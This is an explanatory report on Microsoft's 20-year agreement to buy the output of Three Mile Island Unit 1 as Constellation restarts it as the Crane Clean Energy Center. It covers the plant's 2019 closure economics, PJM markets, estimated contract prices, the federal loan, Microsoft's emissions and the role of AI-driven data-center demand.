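# Microsoft's 2024 agreement with Constellation Energy to restart Three Mile Island Unit 1

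## The reactor, its closure in 2019 and how its power is sold

On September 20, 2024, Constellation Energy, which owns the largest fleet of nuclear plants in the United States, announced that Microsoft would buy 20 years of output from Three Mile Island Unit 1, a closed reactor in Pennsylvania. Relying on that contract, Constellation is restarting the 835-megawatt reactor as the Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center ("Crane"), named after a late chief executive of Constellation's former parent company.

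### Two reactors on one island

Three Mile Island is in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles southeast of Harrisburg. Most people know the name from the accident of March 28, 1979, when a cooling failure partly melted the core of Unit 2, a few months after that reactor began commercial operation. Unit 2 never ran again and is not part of the agreement with Microsoft. Its current owner, EnergySolutions, is dismantling it.

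Unit 1 stands next to Unit 2 but is a "fully independent facility", according to Constellation's announcement of the deal (2024). It is a pressurized water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, and the steam drives a turbine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its operating license in April 1974 and renewed it in October 2009, with an expiry date of April 2034, according to the NRC web page *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*. Unit 1 was down for refueling when the accident happened at Unit 2 in March 1979, and the accident kept it shut until October 1985.

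Constellation says it bought the reactor in 1999. The buyer at the time was AmerGen, a joint venture that the utility group Exelon later came to own in full. Exelon split off its power plants as Constellation in 2022, so company documents about the 2019 closure carry Exelon's name.

### How Unit 1 earned its money

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a plant produces electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures how much it has produced. Constellation gives Unit 1's capacity before closure as 837 MW, so at full power it produced 837 MWh an hour, or about 20,000 MWh a day. In 2018, a year without a refueling stop, the reactor generated 7.3 million MWh. Wholesale electricity is priced per MWh, so at that output a $1 change in the price changed the plant's annual revenue by more than $7 million.

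Unit 1 sold its power in the markets of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania. The largest of these markets, the energy market, accounted for about 59% of wholesale electricity costs in 2024, according to PJM (2025). Each day PJM accepts generators' offers for the next day from the cheapest upward until they cover demand plus a reserve. The most expensive offer it needs largely sets the price that every accepted generator in the area receives. A real-time market then settles differences from the day-ahead plan, with new prices every five minutes at more than 10,000 points on the grid.

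PJM also pays generators for being available when demand peaks, through a separate capacity market. PJM's *Capacity Market (RPM)* compares capacity to the parking spaces that a shopping mall builds for its busiest day, many of which stand empty the rest of the year. Generators bid in an auction, normally three years ahead, and those whose bids are accepted must deliver in an emergency or pay a penalty. The price averaged $45.57 per MW per day for the year from June 2024. For the year from June 2028, PJM (2026) reported a price of $325, the maximum that federal regulators allow. An 835 MW plant would earn about $14 million a year at the first price and $99 million at the second, though somewhat less in practice because PJM pays only for the output it expects a plant to deliver at times of highest risk.

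Smaller payments for balancing the grid made up about 3% of wholesale costs in 2024. A generator can also sign a long-term contract with a single buyer, which replaces an uncertain market price with an agreed one. Unit 1 struggled because it depended heavily on the market price.

### Why it closed

Hydraulic fracturing of shale had made natural gas cheap, so gas plants could sell electricity for less than it cost to produce at Unit 1. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Three Mile Island fights once again for its nuclear survival* (2017) compared the average cost of nuclear power in 2016, about $34 per MWh, with a wholesale price of $20 to $30.

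Unit 1's difficulty was its fixed costs rather than its fuel. In March 2019 Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimated the cost of producing one more MWh at $8.50 for a nuclear plant and $24.21 for an efficient gas plant. But a nuclear plant must also pay for operators, armed guards and maintenance, however low the price of its power. Unit 1's payroll alone was about $60 million, or about $8 per MWh.

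A site with two reactors spreads such costs over roughly twice the output. According to the Inquirer, production costs at single-reactor plants were 22% higher. AP (2019) attributed Unit 1's disadvantage to the accident, which had left the site with one reactor.

Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) estimates how much each nuclear plant earned above or below its costs. The table compares Unit 1 with Peach Bottom, a two-reactor Exelon plant in the same state. Figures are in dollars per MWh, and a minus sign marks a shortfall.

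| Year | Average PJM energy price | Unit 1 | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 71.13 | 40.7 | 53.7 |
| 2012 | 35.23 | −9.6 | 2.3 |
| 2013 | 38.66 | 0.9 | 12.3 |
| 2014 | 53.14 | 13.7 | 25.5 |
| 2015 | 36.16 | −6.8 | 5.8 |
| 2016 | 29.23 | −12.4 | −2.2 |
| 2017 | 30.99 | −10.3 | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 38.24 | −3.8 | 11.9 |

At 2016 output, a shortfall of $12.40 per MWh comes to about $88 million. Local price differences may explain part of the gap between the two plants. Still, in early 2019 Monitoring Analytics judged only three nuclear plants in PJM uneconomic (Three Mile Island, and Perry and Davis-Besse in Ohio), and each had only one working reactor.

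Exelon reported larger losses than the monitor's figures imply. Exelon (2017) stated that the plant had not made a profit in five years, and in a letter to PJM quoted by Utility Dive, the company put its losses over five years at more than $300 million. The monitor's figures, multiplied by the plant's output, give a net loss of a little under $100 million for 2012 to 2016, with surpluses in two of those years. Exelon may have counted costs that the monitor left out. It was also asking the state for help at the time, so the larger number warrants some caution. Both accounts show that the plant was losing money when Exelon decided to close it. Unit 1 had also failed to clear three PJM capacity auctions in a row, so it could not count on capacity payments.

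Illinois, New York and later New Jersey approved "zero-emission credits" to support their reactors. Electricity customers fund these payments for carbon-free nuclear power through their bills. In May 2017 Exelon announced that it would close Unit 1 in 2019 unless Pennsylvania adopted something similar. Gas producers and large manufacturers objected that the state should not favor one industry, and that customers had already paid for the nuclear fleet through the rates utilities charged during the move to competitive markets. Joe Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told state legislators that Unit 1 was the only reactor in Pennsylvania at risk. He said the region had "plenty of capacity".

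Two rescue bills, House Bill 11 and Senate Bill 510, were before the legislature in spring 2019. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) put the proposed rescue at $500 million. Neither bill advanced. Exelon's *Three Mile Island Unit 1 To Shut Down By September 30, 2019* (2019) confirmed the closure on May 8, because the company had to order new fuel by June 1 and saw no prospect of a law before then.

Operators took the reactor offline at midday on September 20, 2019, after 709 days of continuous operation, a record for the site according to World Nuclear News' *Three Mile Island retired after 45 years*. It closed for economic reasons, not because of a fault in the reactor.

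### What the closure left behind

Workers had removed all the fuel from the reactor by September 26. (The NRC's page once gives September 26 as the date operations ended, but its table and the company's records give September 20.) The used fuel went first into cooling pools and later into dry storage, in sealed canisters above ground. Exelon planned to cut the staff from about 700 to 50 by 2022.

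Exelon chose to decommission the plant itself by a method called SAFSTOR, in which the owner secures a closed reactor, leaves it standing for decades and dismantles it later. The cooling towers and other large components were to stay until 2074, and the NRC still lists 2079 as the estimated date for closing the site. Exelon estimated the total cost at $1.2 billion.

Hardly anyone planned for the reactor to restart. In its report on the closure notice, Utility Dive wrote that restarting the plant would not be possible. But decommissioning was slow and left most of the heavy equipment in place. According to Nuclear News' *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan* (2025), the owner never fully decommissioned the reactor in the five years before the deal. A restart still required substantial work. Constellation listed the turbine, the generator, the main transformer and the cooling and control systems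 as needing investment, and the NRC has to authorize operation again.

### What changed after 2019

In 2021 PJM expected its summer peak demand to grow by 0.3% a year over the following decade. Its January 2026 forecast was 3.6% a year, which would bring the peak to about 222,000 MW in 2036, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. The outlook seems to have changed during 2022. PJM Inside Lines, the grid operator's news site, used the words "slight growth" in its headline for the January 2022 forecast and "fueled by data centers" to describe growth in its headline a year later.

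At the time of the deal, most of this growth was still a forecast. According to Monitoring Analytics, the average load on PJM's grid was 89,274 MW in 2024, slightly below the 90,308 MW of 2018. The average energy price in 2024 was $33.74 per MWh, also lower than in 2018, when Unit 1 was running at a loss. The 2024 energy market alone gave little reason to reopen the plant, but the outlook had improved, and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had created tax credits for nuclear power.

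Demand and prices have since risen, as forecast. In 2025 PJM's average load reached 92,568 MW and its average energy price rose to $50.73 per MWh. In the July 2026 capacity auction, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of the supply its reliability standard requires, in contrast to the "plenty" of 2019. For 2026 Monitoring Analytics projects a surplus of $22.50 per MWh at Davis-Besse, one of the two Ohio plants that, like Unit 1, had looked uneconomic. Unit 1 would probably be making money now if it had stayed open. It is less clear whether a restart will be profitable, because Constellation must first recover the cost of rebuilding the plant.

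Data centers, which house the servers behind AI and other online services, account for much of the expected growth. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts their present share of US electricity at roughly 4.5% and their expected share of demand growth over the next five years at more than 40%. The underlying estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which modeled electricity use from planned shipments of computing equipment. Its central figure for 2030 is 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The range is wide partly because of unknowns such as how many chips companies will install and how heavily they will use them. In January 2026, PJM lowered its own forecast for the summer peak of 2028 by 4,400 MW, partly because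 it had begun to vet planned data centers more strictly, according to Utility Dive.

### Ways to buy a plant's output

A company that wants electricity from a particular plant usually signs a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to pay the generator on agreed terms. Under a physical PPA, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity at a point on the grid and must then use or resell it.

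Under a virtual PPA, the generator sells its electricity into the market, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and an agreed one. If the agreed price is $60 per MWh (an invented figure), the buyer owes the generator $20 per MWh when the market price is $40, and the generator owes the buyer $15 when it is $75. The generator ends up with $60 either way, and the buyer takes on the price risk while still buying its own electricity from its usual supplier. In return, the buyer normally receives certificates that let it claim the plant's clean energy as its own.

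Microsoft has promised to buy power equal to Crane's entire production, but without running wires from the plant to new data centers nearby, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen*. Crane's electricity will flow into PJM's grid and mix with power from other plants. This differs from co-location, in which a customer builds its data center beside a power plant and takes electricity from it directly.

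The plant's link to Microsoft's data centers is an accounting practice called carbon-free matching, in which a company buys as much carbon-free electricity as it consumes. A company that matches over a whole year can buy solar power produced at noon and count it against what its servers use at midnight, when the grid may be running on gas. Hourly matching rules that out and favors nuclear plants, which produce power day and night. In its announcement, Constellation described the purchase as part of Microsoft's goal to match the power its data centers use in PJM with carbon-free energy, but did not specify whether the matching would be yearly or hourly.

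## What Microsoft agreed to buy and what the restart costs

Constellation has published the length, size and general form of its contract with Microsoft, but not the price. All public price estimates come from outside analysts.

### The published terms

Constellation's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on the day of the announcement, includes slides for a conference call with investors. The slides describe a fixed-price agreement for the plant's full output over 20 years. Constellation puts that output at 835 MW, or about 7 million MWh a year, and calls the contract its largest power purchase agreement ever. At the time, it expected to restart Crane in 2028 and run it until at least 2054.

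Constellation said Microsoft is buying all of the unit's energy, capacity and clean energy attributes, Utility Dive reported. At the price in PJM's latest capacity auction, the capacity is worth about $14 for each MWh the plant produces, so comparing Microsoft's price with the energy price alone overstates the premium.

Deliveries depend on regulatory approval. The plant's license expires in 2034, so Constellation will have to renew it to supply power for the full 20 years of the agreement.

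### What the companies have kept private

On the call, Constellation's executives declined to say how much the contract would earn. They have not said whether the fixed price stays flat or rises by a set percentage each year. If inflation runs at 2.5%, a flat price of $98 per MWh will be worth about $60 in today's money after 20 years.

The settlement method is also unknown. Constellation wrote in its filing that Microsoft "will purchase the output", which could describe a physical PPA, but Utility Dive later called the contract virtual. Either way, someone bears the risk that prices will differ by location. Electricity can be cheap near Harrisburg when it is expensive near a data center elsewhere in PJM, and the public cannot tell which company loses money when that happens.

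It is also unclear who pays if the plant is late or never runs. Evan Caron, a co-founder of the clean-technology investor Montauk Climate, told The Washington Post in October 2024 that Microsoft could probably abandon the deal after delays or cost overruns. Constellation would then need another buyer willing to pay a premium. This was an outsider's guess. With a fixed price, Constellation would presumably absorb any overrun unless the contract provides otherwise.

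### What Microsoft is probably paying

Within days, two Wall Street firms published estimates of what Microsoft would pay for the power. Morgan Stanley estimated $98 per MWh, compared with market prices of around $50. Jefferies estimated $110 to $115, according to a Reuters report by Srivastava, *Microsoft may pay Constellation premium in Three Mile Island power agreement*. *Jefferies Believes Microsoft Will Shell Out Decent Premium To Constellation Energy* (Nair, 2024) gives the Jefferies minimum as $112 and compares it with about $60 for wind and solar power in the same region.

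The analysts probably worked backwards from what Constellation told investors. The company had disclosed the plant's expected output and the yearly spending on the restart, and had raised its target for growth in base earnings per share from at least 10% a year to at least 13% through 2030. Zimbardo later used company guidance to estimate the price of another Constellation contract. Estimates made this way can be far off, as the gap between the two firms' figures suggests.

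The size of Microsoft's premium depends on the benchmark. Morgan Stanley's $50 was well above PJM's average energy price for 2024, so it presumably reflected higher prices expected in later years or included capacity. Adding the latest capacity price to the 2025 average energy price of about $51 gives about $65. Against that rough benchmark, the premium is $33 if Microsoft pays Morgan Stanley's estimated price and $47 if it pays the Jefferies minimum. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had agreed to pay more than current prices.

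Constellation's chief financial officer, Dan Eggers, said in the U.S. Department of Energy podcast *GridTalk # 425* (2024) that some customers value power that is clean and available around the clock, and that Microsoft was willing to pay for both.

### Revenue, budget and tax credit

An 835 MW plant running at 95% of its capacity produces about 6.95 million MWh a year (835 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.95). The 95% rate is a reasonable assumption for Crane, since Unit 1 reached 96.3% in its last year. The output would be worth about $680 million a year at $98 per MWh and $780 million at $112. Jefferies estimated annual revenue of about $785 million by 2030, which is its $112 price multiplied by Constellation's figure of 7 million MWh.

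Constellation budgeted about $1.6 billion for the restart, or roughly $1,900 per kilowatt of capacity. It planned to spend $75 million in 2024, $350 million in 2025, $625 million in 2026, $425 million in 2027 and $125 million in 2028. Building a new reactor costs far more. The most recent new reactors in the United States, in Georgia, went $17 billion over budget, which is more than ten times the entire budget for the restart.

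The published estimate of the restart's cost has remained $1.6 billion since 2024. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity*, from October 2026, still gives a cost of about that much. The work may be on budget, or the firm may be repeating the original estimate.

Constellation also expects a federal tax credit of roughly $30 per MWh, the Inflation Reduction Act's clean electricity production credit (section 45Y of the tax code). In its third-quarter results, Constellation (2024) said it expected Crane to qualify for its first ten years of operation. The credit would bring in about $210 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the decade, which is more than the restart budget. CleanTechnica's *Refurbished Three Mile Island Payment Structure Is Not Quite What It Seems* (2024) reached $4 billion by counting the credit for all 20 years of the contract.

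Constellation said it expected this before Congress changed the clean-energy credits in July 2025. The new law ended this credit early for wind and solar but kept it for nuclear power, so Crane probably still qualifies.

The table gives a rough estimate of what the contract is worth to Constellation, in millions of dollars per year before interest and income tax. It assumes that Crane costs $50 per MWh to run, an invented figure somewhat above the cost implied by Unit 1's losses before 2019.

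| Price per MWh | Revenue | After running costs | With the tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (market price cited by Morgan Stanley) | 350 | 0 | 210 |
| $98 (Morgan Stanley estimate) | 680 | 330 | 540 |
| $112 (Jefferies minimum) | 780 | 430 | 640 |

At either estimate of Microsoft's price, Constellation would recover the $1.6 billion in about three years of operation. At $50, recovery would take almost eight years and depend entirely on the tax credit, so Constellation would earn nothing after the credit expired. Morgan Stanley estimated that Crane could add $445 million to Constellation's net income, which is consistent with the table after taxes are deducted. Constellation disclosed only that the project's return, calculated as if it had borrowed nothing, exceeded its double-digit threshold.

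### Why Crane costs more than Clinton

In June 2025 Constellation signed a second 20-year contract with a technology company, Meta, which agreed to buy the clean energy attributes of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois from June 2027. Constellation did not disclose that price either. Jefferies estimated it at about $80 per MWh, compared with at least $110 for Microsoft's contract, according to Energy Connects' *Meta's Deal for Nuclear Power Is Likely Cheaper Than Microsoft's, Jefferies Says* (2025). Utility Dive, also citing Jefferies, put Meta's price nearer $70, with an upper range of $80 to $88.

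Zimbardo's explanation was that Clinton is already running, whereas Constellation has to rebuild Crane before it can sell its power. To recover the $1.6 billion restart budget over 20 years with a 10% annual return, Constellation needs about $188 million a year, or $27 per MWh. That is enough to account for most of the roughly $30 gap between the two Jefferies estimates. On the same basis, a 50% cost overrun would add another $13 or $14 per MWh.

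The match is only approximate, because a tax credit should reduce the price Crane needs, and Clinton sells into a different regional market. Jefferies and the consultancy ClearView Energy Partners also attributed Clinton's discount to the fact that Meta will not physically take the plant's power, but that explains little if Microsoft's contract is also virtual.

### The reaction on the stock market

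Constellation's shares rose about 22% on September 20, 2024, to nearly $255. The company had about 314 million shares, so its market value rose by roughly $14 billion in a day, about nine times what it planned to spend on Crane. One 835 MW plant could hardly justify that increase, so investors were probably also betting that Constellation could sell power from its other reactors at similar prices.

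After the deal was announced, Morgan Stanley raised its target price for Constellation from $233 to $313 and became more optimistic about Public Service Enterprise Group and Vistra, which also own nuclear plants. Jefferies wrote that customers would pay "material premiums for virtual nuclear deals". Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, told analysts that the contract would encourage more deals, including some for data centers beside power plants and others tied to license renewals or increases in a plant's output.

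More deals followed, but if Jefferies is right about Clinton, the price Microsoft accepted did not become the standard for plants already in operation. On November 25, 2026, Constellation's shares closed at $235.28, their lowest in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Constellation Energy Falls to $235.28, Undercutting Its Prior Annual Low* (2026). That was below their price on the day of the Microsoft announcement but above the roughly $209 of the day before it.

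### The federal loan

In September 2024 Constellation presented the restart as a private investment. In its slides, it described the project as "100% funded by Constellation and Microsoft", in contrast to plants that customers pay for through their utility bills. The company said it would not seek "a penny in grant money" from the state or federal government, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

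Two weeks later The Washington Post reported that Constellation had asked the US Department of Energy in May for a $1.6 billion loan guarantee, equal to the entire restart budget. Under a guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower defaults, so the lender accepts a lower interest rate. CleanTechnica accused Constellation of telling only part of the story. The company had technically kept its pledge, since a loan is not a grant, but people reading "100% funded by Constellation and Microsoft" would not have known that it had already applied for federal backing.

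On November 18, 2025, the department closed a smaller loan of $1 billion (*Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania*, 2025). Constellation can draw on the money until September 2030 and must repay it with interest by November 2055, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The loan could cover about five-eighths of the restart budget. The 2025 tax law had given the department's loan program authority to lend $250 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Constellation Gets $1 Billion Loan to Open Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*.

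Critics ask why a project with Microsoft as its customer needs public money. Caron complained that a large technology company was getting its way "on the backs of ratepayers and taxpayers". The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes subsidies, argues that the government should not help pay for power that would otherwise be unprofitable. Straight Arrow News' *Why the government is spending $1B to restart Three Mile Island* reports that Constellation itself had said the Microsoft contract made a subsidy unnecessary.

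Constellation's main reply is that taxpayers are protected because its entire value of more than $80 billion would stand behind any loan. When the Post asked about the guarantee, the company called the idea that taxpayers were taking on risk "fanciful". The department's project page, *EDF Project: Crane Restart*, confirms that under the final terms, Constellation's full credit and balance sheet back the loan. If the restart failed, Constellation would still owe the money, and taxpayers would lose only if the company could not pay.

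A safe loan can still be a subsidy if the borrower pays less interest than a private lender would charge. Constellation (2025) acknowledged that the loan would lower its financing cost. John Parsons, an energy economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had estimated that the original $1.6 billion guarantee would save the company up to $122 million. If the saving shrank in proportion to the loan, the $1 billion loan would save it up to about $76 million. The tax credit is worth more than 25 times as much, although the loan has drawn much of the criticism. Parsons favored reopening the plant because he wanted Microsoft to buy carbon-free power rather than coal power.

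Greg Beard, a senior adviser to the Energy Department's loan office, said Constellation could have finished the project without federal funding, according to Dalton (2025), in *Constellation Secures $1 Billion Federal Loan For Three Mile Island Restart*. He argued that the loan would lower the cost of capital and "make power cheaper for those PJM ratepayers".

The second half of that argument is weak. Crane may well lower prices in PJM by adding supply, but by Beard's own account Constellation could have added the same supply without the loan. Since Microsoft's price is fixed, cheaper borrowing should mainly benefit Constellation's shareholders, unless the contract passes some of the saving on to Microsoft.

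The loan would help electricity customers if it brought the restart forward. T&D World's *DOE Grants $1 Billion Loan to Restart Constellation's Crane Clean Energy Center* quotes a statement in which Dominguez credited federal energy agencies with making it possible to "vastly expedite this restart". But in June 2025, five months before the loan closed, Constellation had already moved its target from 2028 to 2027.

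### Jobs and the state economy

Supporters also cite benefits for Pennsylvania, usually 3,400 direct and indirect jobs, $16 billion in additional state GDP and more than $3 billion in state and federal taxes. These figures come from a study by the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, commissioned by the Pennsylvania Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents unions whose members stand to gain work from the restart.

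Studies of this kind often count the activity a project brings without subtracting what the same workers and money would have produced elsewhere, so the larger totals are little help in judging whether the restart is a good use of public money. The number of permanent jobs at the plant, about 600, is easier to check. By June 2026 Constellation had more than 550 full-time employees on site, including 80 operators in training. About 145 of the employees had worked there before the plant closed in 2019.

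## Why Microsoft signed and how far AI caused the restart

Microsoft presented the purchase as a climate measure. In the September 2024 release, Bobby Hollis, its vice president for energy, called the agreement a milestone in the company's efforts to "help decarbonize the grid". He tied it to Microsoft's commitment to become carbon negative, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. Constellation said Microsoft wanted carbon-free energy to match the power its data centers use in PJM.

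Hollis also mentioned the grid's "capacity and reliability needs". He repeated the point in a June 2025 statement in Constellation's *Central Pennsylvania Rallies in Support of the Crane Clean Energy Center*. Microsoft has a commercial interest in meeting these needs, since it cannot run new data centers in PJM unless the grid has enough power for them, and its contract covers Crane's capacity as well as its energy.

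The release quotes nine people, from Constellation's chief executive to a township supervisor. None of them mentions AI.

### Where the AI explanation came from

Journalists linked the restart to AI the same day. In *Microsoft Deal Would Reopen Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant To Power AI*, Halper (2024) wrote in The Washington Post that the restart would be a bold advance in the technology industry's search for electricity "to support its boom in artificial intelligence". He added that no US nuclear plant had ever returned to service after decommissioning or sold its whole output to one customer.

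Headlines often linked the restart to AI more definitely than the articles under them did. The opening paragraph of *Microsoft inks deal to restart Three Mile Island to power AI* (Behr, 2024, E&E News) mentions only Microsoft's "expanding network of data centers". *The AI boom may give Three Mile Island a new life* (Levy and O'Brien, 2024, AP) also begins with data centers and carbon-free energy. The headline of NPR's story on WBHM, *Three Mile Island nuclear plant will reopen to power Microsoft data centers*, was more exact, because the data centers run both cloud computing and AI.

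Some early coverage was careless. Latitude Media's *Why Microsoft is reviving the Three Mile Island nuclear plant* (2024) described a "$16-billion plan". That figure is ten times the restart budget and seems to be the estimated boost to Pennsylvania's economy. The article also called Microsoft the first technology giant to turn to large-scale nuclear power for AI, although Amazon had bought a data center campus beside Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant six months earlier.

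The financial press gave the same explanation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Hefty Price for Three Mile Island Clean Power* (2024) presented analysts' price estimates in the context of a race among technology companies to secure electricity for AI.

Constellation adopted this language later. In its 2024 release, it quoted an Energy Department official on "the fight against climate change". In its November 2025 release on the federal loan, it wrote of data centers needed "to help America win the AI race" and quoted a Republican senator on "the AI revolution". The plant and the contract were the same, but the Trump administration had replaced the Biden administration, and the company probably chose its arguments accordingly.

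Microsoft itself later linked the restart to AI in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report*, which describes nuclear energy as a possible way to meet "growing demand from datacenters and AI infrastructure" and gives the Crane contract as an example. So the journalists of 2024 were broadly right about the motive, though they had little information from either company.

Microsoft's published figures do not separate AI from its other computing, so it is harder to establish how much of the demand comes from AI. Its electricity use was already growing quickly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), consumption rose by about 30% a year between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2022, and by about 27% a year from then until fiscal 2025. (Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30.) But the yearly increase grew from 2.9 million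 megawatt-hours in fiscal 2021 to 7.2 million in fiscal 2025. AI may well have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but even without it Microsoft would have needed a lot of new electricity for ordinary cloud services.

### Microsoft's climate pledges

In 2020 Microsoft pledged to become carbon negative by 2030. It also intends to remove as much carbon by 2050 as it has ever emitted, according to OPB's *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* (2026). Its emissions have risen since the pledge. The table uses Microsoft's own figures, with emissions in millions of metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The last two columns show emissions from purchased electricity, the first after subtracting Microsoft's clean-energy purchases and the second using the local grids' average emission rates.

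| Fiscal year | Electricity used (million MWh) | Total emissions | Electricity, after clean-energy purchases | Electricity, at grid average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 0.46 | 4.3 |
| 2022 | 18.2 | 13.6 | 0.29 | 6.4 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 0.26 | 10.0 |
| 2025 | 37.0 | 20.3 | 2.71 | 12.0 |

Microsoft's total emissions rose 25% in fiscal 2025. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) highlighted a 945% jump in emissions from purchased electricity, although consumption rose only 24%. Most of that jump came from Microsoft's decision in February 2025 to stop buying "unbundled" renewable energy certificates, each of which lets the holder claim a MWh of clean power without buying the electricity itself. Many of the certificates came from wind and solar farms that would have run anyway, and S&P Global (2026) noted that critics have long called the practice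 greenwashing. Calculated at the grid's average emissions rate, Microsoft's emissions from electricity rose by about 21%, which is closer to the physical change.

Microsoft had also promised to match all of its annual electricity use with renewable energy by 2025. Nakagawa and Walsh announced in *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* that it had done so. According to the fact sheet, on-site generation and long-term contracts covered 34.5 million of the 37 million MWh, or 93%, and Microsoft counted the renewable share of ordinary grid power toward the rest.

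A stricter target is now in doubt. Microsoft had aimed to match its consumption hour by hour by 2030. In May 2026 Marsh and Ford (2026), in *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets*, reported for Bloomberg that the company was considering whether to delay this goal or drop it. Talks were continuing, and a spokesperson would discuss only the annual goal. This matters for Crane because hourly matching favors nuclear power. (Bloomberg describes the hourly target as renewable, which would strictly exclude nuclear power, but Microsoft now prefers the term "carbon-free electricity", which includes it.)

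Microsoft has not dropped its pledge to become carbon negative by 2030. Melanie Nakagawa, the company's chief sustainability officer, told GeekWire that it was still focused on reaching that goal. When Axios asked whether Microsoft was on track, she did not directly say that it was.

### Crane's share of Microsoft's demand

Constellation calls the deal its largest ever. Crane is expected to generate 7 million MWh a year, which is 19% of the electricity Microsoft used in fiscal 2025 and slightly less than the increase in Microsoft's use that year.

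Crane would cover a much larger share of Microsoft's electricity use within PJM. Microsoft published its electricity use by location for the first time in 2026. Its own data centers in Virginia and Chicago, which are in PJM's territory, used about 4.4 million MWh in fiscal 2025. Based on those figures, Crane would cover all of their consumption with more than a third of its output left over. It would usually cover their hourly use too, since they average about 500 MW and Crane's capacity is 835 MW.

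That surplus may be gone before the reactor starts. If electricity use at Microsoft's PJM sites grows at the company-wide rate of 24% a year, it will reach 7 million MWh a year by sometime in 2027. The location figures also leave out data centers Microsoft leases from other companies, so its true consumption in PJM is already higher.

### Does the restart reduce emissions?

The case for Microsoft's claim is that Crane is not running now, so if the contract brings it back, the grid gains 7 million MWh of carbon-free electricity a year. A contract with an operating reactor may add nothing, since the plant would probably have produced the same power for someone else. But some contracts may keep a reactor from closing. Meta's contract with Clinton, for example, starts when an Illinois subsidy for that plant expires and supports its operation for another two decades, according to BIC Magazine's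 *Constellation, Meta sign 20-year nuclear energy deal*. If Clinton would otherwise have closed, Meta's money preserves carbon-free supply, which helps the climate as much as restoring it.

By Microsoft's figures, its electricity in North America carried average emissions of 0.3 metric tons per MWh in fiscal 2025. At that rate, Crane's 7 million MWh a year would avoid roughly 2.1 million tons of emissions, equal to a tenth of Microsoft's total. The actual reduction could be larger, because extra nuclear output tends to displace the most expensive plants on the grid, which usually burn gas or coal.

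Almost none of this saving would show up in Microsoft's reported emissions. In fiscal 2025, the company reported 1,232 tons from purchased electricity in North America after subtracting clean-energy purchases, compared with 6.3 million tons at the grid average. Crane can help keep the reported figure near zero as consumption grows. Because the plant had been shut, its power would also support a claim of near-zero emissions better than certificates from old wind farms do.

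The main objection is that Microsoft's new demand will absorb the new supply. Crane adds 7 million MWh, but Microsoft's data centers use at least that much more, so the gas plants keep running. More broadly, the 2024 Bloomberg article reported that rising demand was leading utilities to build gas plants, which undermined the climate goals of both the utilities and the technology companies.

Whether this defeats the claim depends on what Microsoft would have done without Crane. If it would have built the same data centers anyway, the restart makes emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, even if total emissions still rise. If Microsoft can expand only because of the contract, the new supply and the new demand roughly cancel out. The first possibility looks more likely, because Microsoft's electricity consumption rose by more than Crane's annual output in fiscal 2025, while the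 reactor was shut, and Crane's power is not reserved for any particular building.

The MIT economist John Parsons relied on a similar comparison when he argued in the Washington Post that carbon-free power is better than coal power. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, probably the best-known critic of the US restarts, objects to their safety standards rather than to the carbon calculations.

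A weakness of the contract is that it will not reduce emissions until the reactor runs. Microsoft's data centers on the PJM grid draw on its mix of power, which includes gas and coal. They will still physically draw on that mix after the restart, but it will contain more nuclear power.

### Was it the first restart driven by AI?

Companies are trying to restart three closed nuclear plants in the United States. The plants have different buyers and histories, although Tom's Hardware attributed all three restarts to AI in its October 2026 headline, *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*.

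| Plant | Closed | Owner | Buyer of the power | Buyer signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | Holtec | Utility cooperatives | 2023 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 2019 | Constellation | Microsoft | 2024 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | NextEra | Google | 2025 |

The effort to restart Michigan's Palisades nuclear plant came before the Three Mile Island agreement, and AI had little to do with it. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), an AP report, recounts that Holtec bought the plant and began dismantling it. Michigan officials did not want to lose the jobs or the energy, so they encouraged Holtec to reopen it and provided state money. The federal government approved a $1.5 billion loan in 2024. The power will go to cooperatives that supply homes and businesses.

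Crane was the first restart with a technology company as its customer, and Duane Arnold in Iowa followed the same pattern. That plant was due to close in October 2020 because wind and other sources were cheaper, but a storm damaged it in August. A contract with Google now supports the restart of the plant, which has more than 600 MW of capacity.

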